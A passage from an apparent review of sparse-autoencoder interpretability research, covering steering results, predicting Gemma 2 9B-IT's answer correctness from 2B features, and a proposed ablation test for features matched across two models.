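Recent results on controlling behaviour are also mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, *CLaS-Bench*, in which researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction calculated from ordinary activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. In another study they cite, editing sentiment circuits in Gemma 2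 2B improved F1 by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 with another.

Most of these tests start with a known concept and labelled examples, which is where a supervised method should do best. The professor and nurse experiment worked because a person could inspect features without knowing in advance which ones to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend a supervised classifier for a known target, and consider SAEs more promising when a reusable list of features helps with discovery or with many questions at once. Comparing two models is closer to the second case. But the failures on unfamiliar prompts are a reason to doubt that a few features capture a concept completely.

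### Predicting another model's answers

Gallifant and colleagues also report transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B-IT, but the result is about prediction. They gave 9B-IT factual questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark its answers correct or incorrect. They then ran the same questions through the 2B model, encoded its activations and trained a logistic regression to predict whether 9B-IT had answered correctly.

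With the correct supporting text in the prompt, F1 was above 0.8. The 2B features predicted 9B-IT's correctness nearly as well as 9B-IT's own features, and sometimes better. When the researchers changed the supporting text so that it no longer matched the question, scores fell by about 20 points.

A likely explanation is that both models represent whether the prompt contains a usable answer. The classifier learns the connection from 9B-IT's marked answers, and no activations pass between the models. The result is therefore evidence that information about 9B-IT's behaviour can be read from the smaller model, but not that 9B-IT uses corresponding features.

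### Does a matched feature have the same effect in both models?

A stronger test would combine matching with ablation, extending Suvorikova and colleagues' causal similarity to features from two models. Suppose feature $i$ in model A matches feature $j$ in model B. A researcher could run both models on the same text, remove each feature from its own model, and record how the next-token scores change. If the features play the same role, the two sets of changes should be similar across many texts.

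Matching activations alone would miss some differences in the features' effects. The two features' activations could have a correlation of 0.95 even if removing A's feature reduces the advantage of "are" by 1.8 and removing B's reduces it by only 0.1. The rest of B might not use the feature, or another of B's MLPs might supply the same information. Adding B's feature direction when the model processes sentences with singular subjects would help distinguish these cases, since this should have no effect if the rest of B doesn't use the feature.

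Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a similar test for features matched across seeds, paraphrases and languages. They call for two controls, unmatched features and features that activate as often as the matched ones, and both would also work for comparing models. Two SAEs trained on the same model would provide another baseline, as they do for matching.

The test can also check a stitching layer. If $S$ maps A's code to B's, setting A's feature $i$ to zero changes the vector that B receives by

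$$-f_i\,W^B_{dec}\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is column $i$ of $S$. In the earlier three-concept example, the column for French was $(0, 2, 0)$, which B's decoder turns into $(0, 2)$. The column $(-3, -2, 5)$ looks quite different but decodes to the same vector, so B would respond identically. Comparing effects therefore avoids the ambiguity in B's code that makes a direct comparison of feature lists unreliable.

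Existing studies have run parts of this test. The closest is Chen and colleagues' experiment with language directions, in which the German direction from Gemma 2 2B worked in the 9B model but the Greek one did not. They also compared how GPT-2 features contributed to next-token predictions before and after transfer. Both experiments used the residual stream and transferred features with a map between the models, instead of training a separate SAE on the second model.

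Marks and colleagues found evidence that in two models from different families, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote the matching verb, while others carry that information past the clause between subject and verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a singular or plural noun phrase. They labelled these roles by hand and did not match individual features between the models, and the circuits they labelled had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

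No study appears to have matched MLP-output features across two models and compared the effects of ablating each one. Subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B and 9B would be a practical place to start, because the models share a tokeniser and the task has a clear measure of success. Researchers would have to ablate both single pairs of matching features and matching groups across several MLPs, in case the larger model spreads the same step over more layers.
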